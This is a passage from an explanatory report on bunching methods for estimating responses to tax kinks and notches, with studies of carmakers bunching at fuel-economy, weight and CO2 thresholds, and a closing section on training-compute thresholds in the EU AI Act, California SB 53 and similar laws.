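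When there is little bunching at a kink, people may not care much about the tax, or they may care but be unable to adjust. Economists cannot tell which from the bunching at that kink. Denmark had a second, smaller kink, where the amount a worker keeps falls by about 10 percent. If people had responded to it as they did to the top tax, b would have been 0.16, but it was only 0.06. Chetty and colleagues concluded that many workers do not find a small tax difference worth the trouble of changing jobs or hours.

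### The notch method

Kleven and Waseem solved part of this problem by using the gap above a notch as well as the pile-up below it. They published the method in 2013 in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, and Waseem's doctoral thesis, *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, gives a longer account.

The regression is the same as for a kink, but the window need not be symmetrical. Bunching below a notch is usually sharp, so the researcher can set the lower end of the window by eye. The upper end is harder to see because the missing mass thins out gradually. Kleven and Waseem find it from the condition that every case in the excess mass must have come from above the threshold, so the excess mass and missing mass must be equal. They start with the upper end just above the threshold, where the missing mass is far too small, and move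 it up in small steps, refitting the curve each time, until the missing mass equals the excess mass.

The next step measures friction, using the strictly dominated range just above a tax notch. The width of this range is

Δz_D = Δt × z* / (1 − t − Δt)

where z* is the threshold, t is the tax rate below it and Δt is the increase, which applies to the whole income. If the rate rises from 10 to 12.5 percent at 500,000 rupees, the range is 12,500/0.875, or about 14,300 rupees wide. Anyone still in it has failed to adjust, whatever their preferences. The share who do not adjust is therefore

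a* = actual cases in the dominated range / counterfactual cases in the dominated range

and without friction the bunching would have been b/(1 − a*).

At the four upper notches that Waseem reports for self-employed Pakistanis, b ranged from 1.7 to 5.5 and a* from 51 to 86 percent. Correcting for friction made the bunching two to seven times as large. The corrected figures were almost the same at every notch, so the differences in uncorrected bunching came mainly from how many people had failed to adjust. Almost everyone in a dominated range had left it within three years.

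The correction is probably too small. People further above the notch gain less by moving below it, so smaller obstacles can stop them, and the share who fail to adjust should be higher there than in the dominated range. The upper end of the window gives too high an estimate because it shows how far the most responsive people moved. The average response without friction should lie between the corrected estimate and this one.

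To turn the response into an elasticity, Kleven and Waseem consider the person with the highest original income among those who bunch. This person is indifferent between the threshold and the best income above it. Setting the two equally good gives an equation that a computer can solve for the elasticity. A simpler approximation is

e ≈ (Δz*/z*)² / (Δt/(1 − t))

where Δz* is the distance that person moved. With the tax rates above and a move of 10 percent, e is 0.01/0.028, or 0.36. This formula normally gives an upper limit. Because it squares the response, a move of 5 percent would imply an elasticity of only 0.09. A notch can cause heavy bunching even when people are not very sensitive to taxes, since crossing it costs so much at once.

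The method assumes that the counterfactual distribution is smooth, that the people who bunch come from one continuous range above the notch, and that the share who fail to adjust is roughly constant across that range. Waseem considers the third assumption by far the strongest.

A notch may also drive some people out of the market, but this should matter little close to the threshold. A maker who would have sold a 1,002 cc engine loses almost nothing by building a 1,000 cc one instead, so they would have no reason to drop the model. The models that are dropped should mostly be those with much larger engines.

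No engine size is strictly dominated, so a researcher can calculate a* for engines only by assuming that no maker would freely choose a size in some narrow range above the threshold.

### An invented example at 1,000 cc

Suppose a country taxes cars more heavily if their engines exceed 1,000 cc, and a researcher sorts all models on sale by engine size into 20 cc bins. Without the tax, each bin would contain 10 models.

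| Engine size | Models observed | Counterfactual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 961–980 cc | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 981–1,000 cc | 34 | 10 | +24 |
| 1,001–1,020 cc | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| 1,021–1,040 cc | 3 | 10 | −7 |
| 1,041–1,060 cc | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| 1,061–1,080 cc | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| 1,081–1,100 cc | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The excess mass is 24 models, and so is the missing mass. Either is 2.4 bins' worth.

A real researcher would not know that the counterfactual was 10. Suppose that the data run from 781 to 1,240 cc, that every bin not in the table also holds 10 models, and that the fitted curve is simply a flat line at the average of the bins outside the window. The search for the upper end of the window would then go as follows:

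| Upper end of window | Fitted counterfactual per bin | Excess mass | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,020 cc | 9.2 | 24.8 | 7.2 |
| 1,040 cc | 9.6 | 24.5 | 14.1 |
| 1,060 cc | 9.8 | 24.2 | 19.4 |
| 1,080 cc | 10.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

The search stops at 1,080 cc, where the two masses are equal. The evidence that models moved down from above the threshold is that the bins above it are short of models, and that the counts return to normal at the same point where the masses balance. The equality of the masses is not separate evidence, because the procedure continues until they are equal.

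Since 2.4 bins are 48 cc wide, makers would have shrunk every engine up to 1,048 cc if they were all alike and could all adjust. The bins from 1,001 to 1,040 cc would then be empty, and those above 1,060 cc would have lost no models. The actual counts rise gradually from 2 to 6, so makers must differ in how much they lose by shrinking an engine or in how easily they can do it. If every maker who could adjust avoided 1,001 to 1,020 cc, the two models left there imply that 20 percent failed to adjust. Had all makers been able to adjust, the excess mass would have been 24/0.8, or 30 models, which means makers would shrink an engine by up to 60 cc on average. The most responsive makers shrank their engines by up to 80 cc.

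In the earlier model, a maker shrinks its engine if the ideal size is less than √(F/k) above the line. If that distance is 48 cc and the tax burden F is $900 a car, k is 900/48², or about $0.39. Shrinking an engine by 10 cc would then cost its maker $39 a car in lost profit, and shrinking it by 40 cc would cost $625.

The histogram gives only net numbers, so it does not show which 24 of the 34 models in the tall bar would otherwise have been elsewhere. It also does not show whether a maker designed a new engine or used one it already sold abroad, as Fiat may have done in Brazil. Nor does it prove that the tax was the reason, since makers may just have wanted to sell a "1.0". But if the size were merely popular, makers would normally have enlarged some smaller engines too, such as those of 970 cc, leaving fewer in the bins below the tall bar. Those bins are full, which favours the tax as the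 explanation.

### Separating the threshold from round numbers

To remove heaping from their estimates, Kleven and Waseem added regression terms for bins that contain a multiple of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 25,000 or 50,000 rupees. They also added terms for incomes that are round when divided by twelve, since some people round their monthly income. Each term measures the typical pile-up at numbers of that kind. The counterfactual keeps these terms and omits only the terms for the window, so it already has a spike at the threshold. The excess mass is whatever rises above that spike.

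Suppose that in the invented example, 1,200 and 1,400 cc have no legal effect but the bin just below each contains 18 models. The counterfactual for the bin just below 1,000 cc would then also be 18, and the excess mass would fall from 24 to 16. Eight of the models missing from above 1,000 cc would need an explanation other than the legal limit, such as manufacturers wanting to sell a "1.0".

This method depends on finding round numbers that have no legal effects. That is difficult for engines because makers sell the same engine in many countries. A pile-up at 1,399 cc in a country with no tax threshold at 1,400 cc might come from the British tax on company-car fuel. If economists subtracted it as heaping, they would underestimate the response at other thresholds.

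Another approach is to drop everyone who rounds. Waseem separately analysed self-employed Pakistanis who did not report incomes in even thousands. Their incomes were smoothly distributed between the notches but still piled up below each one. This sample leaves out people who responded to the tax by reporting exactly the threshold, so it probably understates the response. Estimates for the full sample were somewhat larger and depended more on the degree of the polynomial.

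Heaping is not a problem if the threshold is not a round number. Pakistani companies pay either a tax on profit or a tax on turnover, whichever is higher. For several years the rates were 35 percent and 0.5 percent, so the two taxes were equal for a company whose profit was 1.43 percent of turnover. Companies bunched sharply at that figure. Small new companies had a profit tax rate of 20 percent, which put their threshold at 2.5 percent, so economists could compare the two groups.

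### How the window changes the result

If the window is too narrow, some of the bunching falls outside it and raises the fitted curve, so the estimate of excess mass is too small. If the window is too wide, the curve spans a long stretch without data, and small differences in its shape have large effects on the estimate.

Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, using 1960s US tax returns from married couples at the income level where tax began. They applied both Saez's method and that of Chetty and colleagues with four different windows.

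| Window around the kink | Elasticity, Saez's method | Elasticity, Chetty and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| ±$1,000 | 0.088 | 0.156 |
| ±$2,000 | 0.157 | 0.247 |
| ±$3,000 | 0.335 | 0.378 |
| ±$4,000 | 0.390 | 0.454 |

Widening the window from $1,000 to $4,000 on each side of the kink more than quadrupled Saez's estimate. Blomquist and colleagues thought the kink might still affect incomes more than $2,000 away but saw no effect beyond $4,000, so a careful researcher could have defended several different estimates from the graph.

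Dekker and colleagues proposed a rule to replace this judgement. The researcher leaves out a trial window, fits a polynomial to the remaining bins and draws a confidence band around it. The researcher chooses the polynomial's degree using a statistical criterion that penalises unnecessary bends. The unbroken run of bins around the threshold that rise above the band becomes the bunching window. The researcher repeats this with many trial windows and uses the bunching window that results most often. For the top Dutch tax threshold, the procedure gave a window from €550 below to €350 above. The window extends further below the threshold than above it, as one would expect if people aim slightly under the threshold to be safe.

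In simulations with a true elasticity of 0.02, the rule identified 99 percent of the people who bunched. When Dekker and colleagues roughly doubled the parameter for how badly people miss their target, it identified only 60 percent, and the estimated elasticity fell to 0.013. With a narrower confidence band, it identified 96 percent. Researchers who use the rule must therefore use their judgement to choose the band instead of the window, and the right band depends on how precisely people can hit their target.

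Errors in the data spread out a pile-up in the same way. British firms must register for value-added tax (VAT) when their taxable turnover passes a threshold. In *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, Liu, Lockwood and colleagues (2019) found a pile-up below this threshold that was less sharp than at many other notches. They treated their estimate as a lower bound because their turnover figures came from corporation tax records, which define turnover slightly differently from the VAT rules. They also found that 43 percent of firms below the threshold had registered voluntarily, often because registered firms can reclaim the tax on what they buy. These firms have no reason to stay below the threshold, so a weak pile-up may mean that many firms do not regard having to register as a burden.

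Economists can check any estimate by changing the degree of the polynomial. At the top Danish threshold, the excess mass hardly changed with the degree. At the smaller threshold, it shrank towards zero as the degree rose, which suggests that the small amount of bunching estimated there came from a poorly fitting curve.

### What bunching cannot identify alone

Blomquist and colleagues have a more basic objection, which no choice of window can meet. In the model that Saez used, each taxpayer has a type n, the income they would earn if there were no tax. With a tax rate of τ they earn n(1 − τ)^e. The people who bunch at a kink are those with

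k/(1 − τ₁)^e ≤ n ≤ k/(1 − τ₂)^e

A higher elasticity e widens this range and so increases bunching, but bunching also increases if more people have types within the range. The amount of bunching alone therefore can't determine both the elasticity and the number of people in the range. Blomquist and colleagues proved that, for a kink, any positive elasticity can fit any observed distribution of incomes, given some distribution of types. They constructed three distributions of types that produce exactly the same distribution of incomes when paired with elasticities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8.

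The invented engine data are ambiguous in a similar way. Suppose that without the tax there would have been 26 models between 1,001 and 1,020 cc, and 3, 5 and 6 in the next three bins. Then 24 makers moved out of the first bin, none by more than 20 cc, and the resulting counts match the table exactly. This counterfactual is odd, but only the assumption of smoothness rules it out. Blomquist and colleagues make the same point about the polynomial, which they call an extrapolation from where there is information to where there is none.

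Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017), an earlier version of the same paper, includes simulations of how large the error can be. With a true elasticity of 0.2, the method of Chetty and colleagues gave an estimate of 0.192 when the distribution of types was fairly flat near the kink, and 0.598 when it had a peak there. Researchers cannot see which case applies in real data.

Saez and Kleven defended the assumption by arguing that any smooth distribution looks like a straight line over a short enough range. If the kink is small, the range is short and the error should be small too. Blomquist and colleagues reply that this is circular, because the length of the range depends on the elasticity, which the researcher is trying to estimate. They are logically right. The problem matters less in practice when other evidence suggests that the elasticity is low, but the estimate then depends partly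 on that evidence.

A more modest response is to report a range of elasticities. Blomquist and colleagues assumed only that the density of types inside the window stays between its values at the two edges. Using the US returns, they put the elasticity between 0.036 and 0.144 with the narrowest window and between 0 and 1.516 with the widest. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert reached the same negative conclusion about kinks and also proposed methods with weaker assumptions. One limits how steeply the distribution of types can rise or fall, and others use taxpayers' characteristics, such as family circumstances, to predict that distribution.

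Notches provide slightly more information than kinks. The pile-up alone is no more informative than at a kink, but without friction, economists could infer the elasticity from the width of the empty range above the notch. Real data rarely have an empty range. Kleven and Waseem's method corrects for friction but assumes that it is constant.

Better evidence comes from a change in the rule. If the same population faces two tax schedules and its preferences stay the same, the median earner is the same type of person under both. Suppose the median income is €50,000 when the tax rate there is 42 percent, and €49,000 when it is 52 percent. The elasticity is then ln(49/50)/ln(48/58), or about 0.11, with no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Applying this method to engines would require a full list of models from before and after a tax change, in a period when nothing else changed what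 makers wanted to build.

Some questions can be answered without an elasticity. Moore uses the bunching at a tax threshold directly to predict how moving the threshold would affect revenue. Blomquist and colleagues accept that bunching at a kink shows that people respond somewhat to the tax, provided that the types are smoothly distributed. Their critique therefore weakens estimates of how strongly firms respond more than it weakens the claim that firms bunch.

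### Tests for a jump

A researcher who only wants to know whether something unusual happens at a threshold can use a density discontinuity test. The economist Justin McCrary published the best-known one in 2008. It divides the data into narrow bins, none of which straddles the threshold, and fits a separate line to the bins on each side, giving more weight to bins near the threshold. The researcher uses the two lines to estimate the height of the distribution just below and just above the threshold, then tests whether the difference between the logarithms of the two heights is larger than chance would produce.

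Matias Cattaneo, Michael Jansson and Xinwei Ma later developed a version that needs no bins. It starts from the cumulative distribution, the share of cases at or below each value. The slope of this curve at any point is the density there, so they estimate the slope on each side of the threshold and compare the two. This removes the arbitrary choice of bin width, but the researcher still has to decide how far from the threshold to look.

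Both tests were meant as a safeguard for another method, regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above a threshold with cases just below it, such as students who barely passed an exam and students who barely failed. The comparison is fair only if people cannot choose their side, and a jump in the density is a sign that they can. *Identifying Causal Effects under Kink Setting* (2024) explains that when people can choose their side, economists turn to bunching methods to study that choice.

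A discontinuity test does not estimate how many cases moved or how far. In the engine example, it would easily detect the drop from 34 models to 2, but it would also detect a drop from 34 to 10 with no models missing above the line, which might happen if 999 cc were merely a popular size. The test can also miss real bunching. The Danish pile-up was spread over both sides of the threshold because people cannot control their earnings exactly, and a hump of that shape need not produce a jump at the threshold. If car makers left a wide safety margin and built 950 cc engines, the excess mass would lie well below 1,000 cc and the jump at the line might be small. Running the test at placebo thresholds as well shows how often jumps of the same size occur where no rule applies.

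## What bunching studies of cars have found

No one has estimated bunching in engine displacement, but economists have estimated it for the fuel economy of cars in North America, their weight in Japan and their carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions in Spain. Carmakers responded to the notches in all three cases, though not always in ways that served the purpose of the rule.

### The US Gas Guzzler Tax

The Gas Guzzler Tax applies to new cars with poor fuel economy but exempts pickups, vans and sport-utility vehicles. Since 1991 it has ranged from $1,000 for cars rated just below 22.5 miles per gallon (mpg) to $7,700 for the least efficient, with steps at 22.5, 21.5, 20.5 and so on. Sallee and Slemrod obtained a list of all taxed cars since 1980, with ratings to a tenth of an mpg, and pooled the steps by looking only at the decimal. If makers ignored the tax, ratings ending in .4 and .5 should be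 about equally common.

Among the taxed cars of 1991 to 2009, 150 had ratings ending in .5, on the lower-tax side, and 99 had ratings ending in .4. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The fact that efficient cars are more common than inefficient ones explains little of the difference, since adjusting for the shape of the distribution raised the expected number of ratings ending in .5 only from 124.5 to 125.4.

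Popular models bunched more. Near a notch, a model with ten times the sales of another was about 10 percentage points more likely to be on the favourable side, as one would expect if changing a model has a fixed cost. The exceptions were mostly ultra-luxury cars, whose buyers may not care about a few hundred dollars.

Sallee and Slemrod also looked for bunching where the tax gave makers no reason for it. They examined 5,422 ratings of cars too efficient to be taxed and 3,236 ratings of light trucks, which were exempt, in the range where cars were taxed. Neither group bunched at .5, which makes it unlikely that the bunching they had found elsewhere came from the engineering or the test procedure.

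The strongest response was at 22.5 mpg, where the tax begins. Based on the distribution further from that line, 57 percent of the cars within 1 mpg of it would be expected to be above it, but 82 percent were. If none of these cars left the market, almost three in five of those that would have been just below the line ended up above it. Crossing the line saves $1,000, more than most other steps, and keeps the car from being officially classed as a gas guzzler.

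The top notch also moved, from 15.0 mpg in 1980 to 19.0 in 1983. Each year, most of the cars that would have been just below the new notch disappeared from that range. Fuel economy was rising across the market, probably because of new fleet-wide standards, so the tax explains the location of the gap better than it explains the general improvement.

A carmaker chooses a car's engine, weight and shape years before production, when it knows the final rating only roughly. Prototype tests then show how close the car is to a notch, and the maker can still fit lighter parts, different tyres or panels that smooth the airflow under the car. Sallee and Slemrod based this account on conversations with industry experts and officials, since makers rarely discuss the practice. Their best-known example is a manual gearbox that forces the driver to shift from first gear to fourth at certain speeds. Other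 companies sell kits that they say disable it.

### Canada's surprise and America's labels

In March 2007 Canada introduced a "feebate", which taxed inefficient vehicles by up to $4,000 and gave rebates of up to $2,000 on efficient ones. The scheme apparently surprised the makers, who had already designed and tested their 2007 models, so those models show how efficient cars were before makers could respond. Sallee and Slemrod matched 812 of them to their 2008 versions. Of the 46 whose tax or rebate changed, 41 moved to a step with a lower tax or a larger rebate.

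General progress in fuel economy could have caused some of these moves, so the cars that were close to a better step in 2007 are more informative. Among those within 0.3 litres per 100 km of one, 28 percent improved by at least that much, compared with about 14 percent of other cars. Of the close cars whose rating changed, 26 just reached the better step or passed it by 0.1 litres, while three stopped short but within 0.2 litres of it.

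The numbers are small, but the study compares each car with its earlier version, so the result does not depend on a fitted curve. The matching left out cars whose displacement changed, so the study would miss any maker that responded by installing an engine of a different size.

Cars also bunch at thresholds that carry no tax. New cars in the United States carry a label with city and highway fuel economy rounded to whole miles per gallon, so 29.49 becomes 29 and 29.50 becomes 30. Among ratings that ended in .4 or .5 before rounding, 56 percent of highway ratings and 54 percent of city ratings ended in .5. For Chrysler, Ford and General Motors, the shares were 59 and 64 percent. Makers evidently expect buyers to notice a difference of one mile per gallon on the label.

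Sallee and Slemrod used the tax to estimate what that difference is worth. Among cars near a .5 with no tax at stake, 45 percent were on the upper side, and each $100 of tax at a notch raised this share by 1.36 percentage points. Near the rounding points for city ratings, 55.1 percent of cars were on the upper side. The extra 10.1 points correspond to a tax of about $743, nearly twice the $385 that one more mile per gallon would save the owner in fuel. But without the top notch, the link between the size of the tax and the amount of bunching almost disappears, so the label results are better evidence that carmakers respond to the rounding than of how much buyers would pay for a higher rating.

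### Weight in Japan

Japan's fuel-economy targets fall in steps as cars get heavier. *Unintended Consequences of Japan's Eco-Car Policies* (Okajima, Okajima and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2010 target as 21.2 km per litre for a 700 kg car and 18.8 for a 710 kg car. A car had to beat its target by 25 percent to earn a partial tax reduction, which meant 26.5 km per litre at 700 kg and 23.5 at 710 kg. A 700 kg car with a fuel economy of 25 km per litre did not qualify, but adding 10 kg would make it eligible while lowering its fuel economy by only 0.1 to 0.2 km per litre.

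*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2018) examines how carmakers responded to this incentive. The rule was meant to save fuel, but compliance also depended on weight, and makers added weight to some cars although the government had no wish for heavier ones. A University of Chicago summary, *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (2018), reports that 10 percent of cars were affected and that they gained 110 kg on average. Okajima and colleagues cite an engineering estimate that this much extra weight makes a car burn about 0.4 litres more per 100 km.

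The evidence is unusually strong because the government introduced a new schedule with steps at different weights. Cars had piled up just above the old steps, and after the change they piled up just above the new ones. If makers had only liked certain weights, or if certain platforms happened to weigh that much, the pile-ups would not have moved. Some steps were also at weights nobody would choose for their own sake, such as the one between 1,760 and 1,770 kg.

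Ito and Sallee also compared cars from 2008 and 2012, before and after Japan introduced tax incentives for individual models that beat their targets. This comparison shows how makers traded extra weight against better fuel economy, which a histogram for a single year cannot show. The 110 kg figure is still an average and depends on the estimated counterfactual, and it does not identify which cars would have been lighter.

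Using data from 2005 to 2021, Okajima and colleagues estimated that cars gained 31 percent in relative market share when makers adjusted them to exceed a weight step. According to their demand model, the adjustments added 102,771 sales of these cars, reduced sales of other cars by only 3,707 and raised CO2 emissions by 133,162 tonnes. This implies that nearly all the extra buyers would otherwise have bought no new car, which is surprising in a market full of similar models. If more of them would otherwise have bought another new car, the increase in emissions would be smaller.

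### Emissions in Spain

Spain's registration tax depends on a car's official CO2 emissions in grams per kilometre (g/km). The rate is zero for cars up to 120 g/km, 4.75 percent of the price from 121 to 160, 9.75 percent from 161 to 200, and 14.75 percent above that. Léon-Gómez, Teixidó and Verde (2024), in *Vehicle taxes as a climate policy instrument*, applied the notch method to new cars sold to private buyers between 2010 and 2020.

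Their yearly estimates at 120 g/km add up to about 388,000 extra cars at or just below the threshold and about €334 million in lost tax. When they pooled all the years, more than 90 percent of the bunching was at this threshold. The estimates at 160 and 200 g/km were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

| Year | Extra cars at or just below 120 g/km | Share of new cars sold | Upper end of window |
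|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 85,850 | 13.6% | 147 g/km |
| 2011 | 34,509 | 8.2% | 126 g/km |
| 2014 | 46,229 | 8.7% | 129 g/km |
| 2017 | 33,704 | 4.7% | 125 g/km |
| 2020 | 7,726 | 1.6% | 124 g/km |

The fall from 2010 to 2011 may be largely because of the method. The 2010 window reaches 27 g/km above the threshold, far more than in any later year, and the counterfactual for that year is a straight line. The later decline is more convincing because the windows for those years are similar.

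Léon-Gómez and colleagues attribute the decline to the tax schedule staying the same since 2008 while European Union (EU) standards made new cars cleaner. As more cars fall well below 120 g/km, fewer makers have a car just above the threshold that they could move below it. This explanation works less well after 2015, when emissions rose slightly. That should have brought cars back towards the threshold, but the bunching share fell from 6.7 percent in 2015 to 1.2 percent in 2019.

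The total is also sensitive to where the window starts. With the years pooled, a window starting at 119 g/km gives 390,621 extra cars, and one starting at 120 gives 111,643. The larger number is more credible, because starting at 118 gives a similar total and makers could easily end up a gram below the line. But Léon-Gómez and colleagues emphasised the estimates with the highest t-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error), which tends to favour large results.

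Spain's thresholds never moved, unlike Japan's, and the data begin two years after the tax did. The number 120 is round, and other countries have used it too: Sallee and Slemrod mention a Swedish rebate for hybrids below 120 g/km. Manufacturers design cars for all of Europe, so part of the Spanish bunching may be a response to rules elsewhere.

### Changes in the product, the measurement and the sales mix

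Suppose a maker sells 100 cars a month in Spain with official emissions of 123 g/km. After the tax takes effect, 30 of the 100 appear at 120 g/km instead. The maker could have brought this about in several ways:

| What the maker does | Official emissions of the 30 cars | Emissions on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Fits lighter parts | 120 g/km | 120 g/km |
| Obtains a better test result for the same car | 120 g/km | 123 g/km |
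| Cuts the price of a 120 g/km version it already sells | 120 g/km | 120 g/km, but the maker may sell more 123 g/km cars abroad |

Each of these responses produces the same histogram of official figures, so a researcher needs other data to tell them apart. In Canada, a comparison of matched models showed that the ratings of particular cars had changed, so the bunching was not just a shift in sales between existing versions. The ratings alone could not show whether the cars also used less fuel on the road.

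A change in the product helps only if the rule measures what it aims to improve. Cars with lighter parts burn less fuel, so the US tax served its purpose a little each time a maker fitted them. Makers in Japan also made real changes to their cars, but the weight they added increased fuel use. Makers can also design a product so that a rule doesn't apply to it. When the US tax reached cars of around 20 mpg in the mid-1980s, the market share of cars rated between 20 and 22.5 mpg dropped sharply, while that of light trucks in the same range jumped. Sallee interpreted this as makers designing vehicles to qualify as trucks, which were exempt.

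Changing only a car's test results does not reduce the harm it causes. In Japan, according to Okajima and colleagues, Tanaka (2020) found that the gap between published and real-world fuel economy was about 6 percent larger at the threshold for the tax reduction. Makers may therefore have improved their test results more than their cars. *The Effects of Fuel Economy Misreporting on Consumer Welfare and Environmental Externalities* (Okajima, Okajima and Nakamura, 2026) examines how persistent misreporting distorted Japanese car buyers' choices before it became public. The Spanish study assumes official emissions figures are accurate, so some of its 388,000 cars may have been no cleaner than the cars they replaced.

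Léon-Gómez and colleagues did not separate redesign from pricing. They observed that makers often sell versions of the same model on both sides of a threshold, so a discount on the cleaner version could have produced some of the bunching without any engineering. Changing the sales mix in this way can lower emissions in one country and raise them in another, because EU standards limit the average emissions of all the cars a maker sells in the Union. If a maker is only just meeting its limit, each cleaner car it sells in Spain lets it sell a dirtier one elsewhere in the Union, and total emissions might not change.

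### The welfare cost of notches

Bunching can be wasteful even when makers really improve their cars. Sallee and Slemrod supposed that an extra mile per gallon is worth $800 to society, which is also the average tax per mile per gallon. Improving a car from 20.4 to 20.5 mpg then saves its maker $800 in tax but is worth only $80 to society. If the change costs $500, the maker gains $300 and society loses $420. Improving a car from 20.5 to 20.6 mpg saves no tax, so its maker will not make a $30 change that would be worth $80 to society.

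In general, a maker accepts any change that costs less than the tax it saves. If the costs are spread evenly between zero and that limit, the average cost is half the tax saved. The net social gain per mile per gallon is therefore

e − τ/2

where e is the social value of one mile per gallon and τ is the average tax saved per mile per gallon among the cars that moved. Sallee and Slemrod estimated τ at $4,766, so each mile per gallon gained in this way cost society about $1,583 more than it was worth. Averaged over all the taxed cars, the loss was $10.50 a car. A smooth tax with the same average rate would have produced a gain of $2.70 a car.

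These figures cover only makers' late adjustments near a notch, so the tax as a whole may still have done more good than harm. They also depend on the $800. If a mile per gallon were worth more than $2,383 to society, the late adjustments would have been beneficial. If makers had improved only the test results, e would be zero and the loss would be about 50% larger.

Notches are simple to administer and easy for buyers to notice, but by these figures those advantages would have to be worth at least $13.20 a car to justify using them. Alan Blinder and Harvey Rosen argued in 1985 that a notch can also avoid paying people for what they would have done anyway. However, a government that only wants to approximate a smooth tax does not have that aim. Sallee and Slemrod concluded that notches are an inefficient substitute for a smooth tax because they give different makers different incentives for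 the same improvement.

Léon-Gómez and colleagues compared the tax Spain lost with the emissions saved, which they estimated at 27,084 tonnes of CO2 over the cars' lifetimes. The lost tax was more than €12,000 per tonne. But their estimate implies only about 11,200 km of driving per car, which is closer to a year's use than a lifetime's. Over 150,000 km, the same improvements would save about 363,000 tonnes, and the lost tax would be about €920 per tonne. Even €920 overstates the cost to society, because buyers and makers kept the lost tax, except for what makers spent on changing their cars.

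## Compute thresholds in AI law and how closely a developer can aim at them

Compute thresholds in AI law are notches, like the car thresholds. But while car makers follow an official test, AI developers calculate their own compute totals, often before training begins.

### The thresholds and what they trigger

The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

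The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training compute exceeds this threshold and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model that can only transcribe speech is not covered by the rules, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP.

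The Commission based its 10^23 threshold on existing products. It estimated the training compute of eight models with roughly one billion parameters at 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. It had proposed a different threshold in its public consultation, but then excluded several smaller models because universities and non-profit groups had trained them only for research. A cluster of models near 10^23 would be weak evidence of strategy by developers, since the Commission put the threshold where commercial models already were.

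These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. It can now restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes that the EU amended the law in 2026, but the amendments do not appear to have changed the 10^25 threshold.

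The United States first used the threshold of 10^26 operations in an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required developers to report on the training and safety testing of models above that threshold, or above 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California kept the 10^26 threshold in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which its governor signed on 29 September 2025. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the duties. Developers must publish a report on a new model before releasing it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks, called a safety framework, and review it every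 year. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law will give large developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026, and a government decree also set its threshold at 10^26. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

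| Rule | Applies from | Threshold | Main duties above it | Company-size test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | August 2025 | 10^23 | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | None |
| EU AI Act | August 2025 | 10^25 | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | None |
| US executive order | October 2023 to January 2025 | 10^26 | Reports to the government | None |
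| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 10^26 | Model reports, incident reports, safety framework | $500 million revenue for the framework |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | January 2026 | 10^26 | Risk assessment, incident monitoring | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 10^26 | Safety framework, incident reports | $500 million revenue |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | 10^26 | Similar to California, with yearly audits from 2028 | Audits only for large developers |

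The US has no federal compute threshold in force. The *FRONTIER Act*, a House bill dated 22 July 2026, would set one at 10^26. A Commerce Department official could raise it but not lower it. The European Commission can adjust the EU's 10^25 threshold in either direction.

### What counts towards the total

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of examples. The developer may then fine-tune it on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards good attempts. SB 53 counts the compute used in the original run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the same developer. The FRONTIER Act has almost the same wording.

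The Commission's guidelines are more detailed. As a general rule, a provider should include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

| Counts towards the EU total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Evaluations and safety tests |
| Generating private synthetic data, including what the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
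| Training earlier models whose parameters go into the new one | Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new one learns from |
| | Failed experiments that only taught the staff something |

The count also continues after release. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of pretraining as part of the same model's life, so a company cannot reset the count by renaming a later stage. This prevents a response like that of the Jerusalem residents whose one large apartment counts as two. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

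The EU requires only modest accuracy. Providers may estimate compute by any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 percent. They report the result to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and must describe how they arrived at it. SB 53 does not specify a method or a margin of error.

### A worked estimate

A common approximation for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

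where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads text. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number in use.

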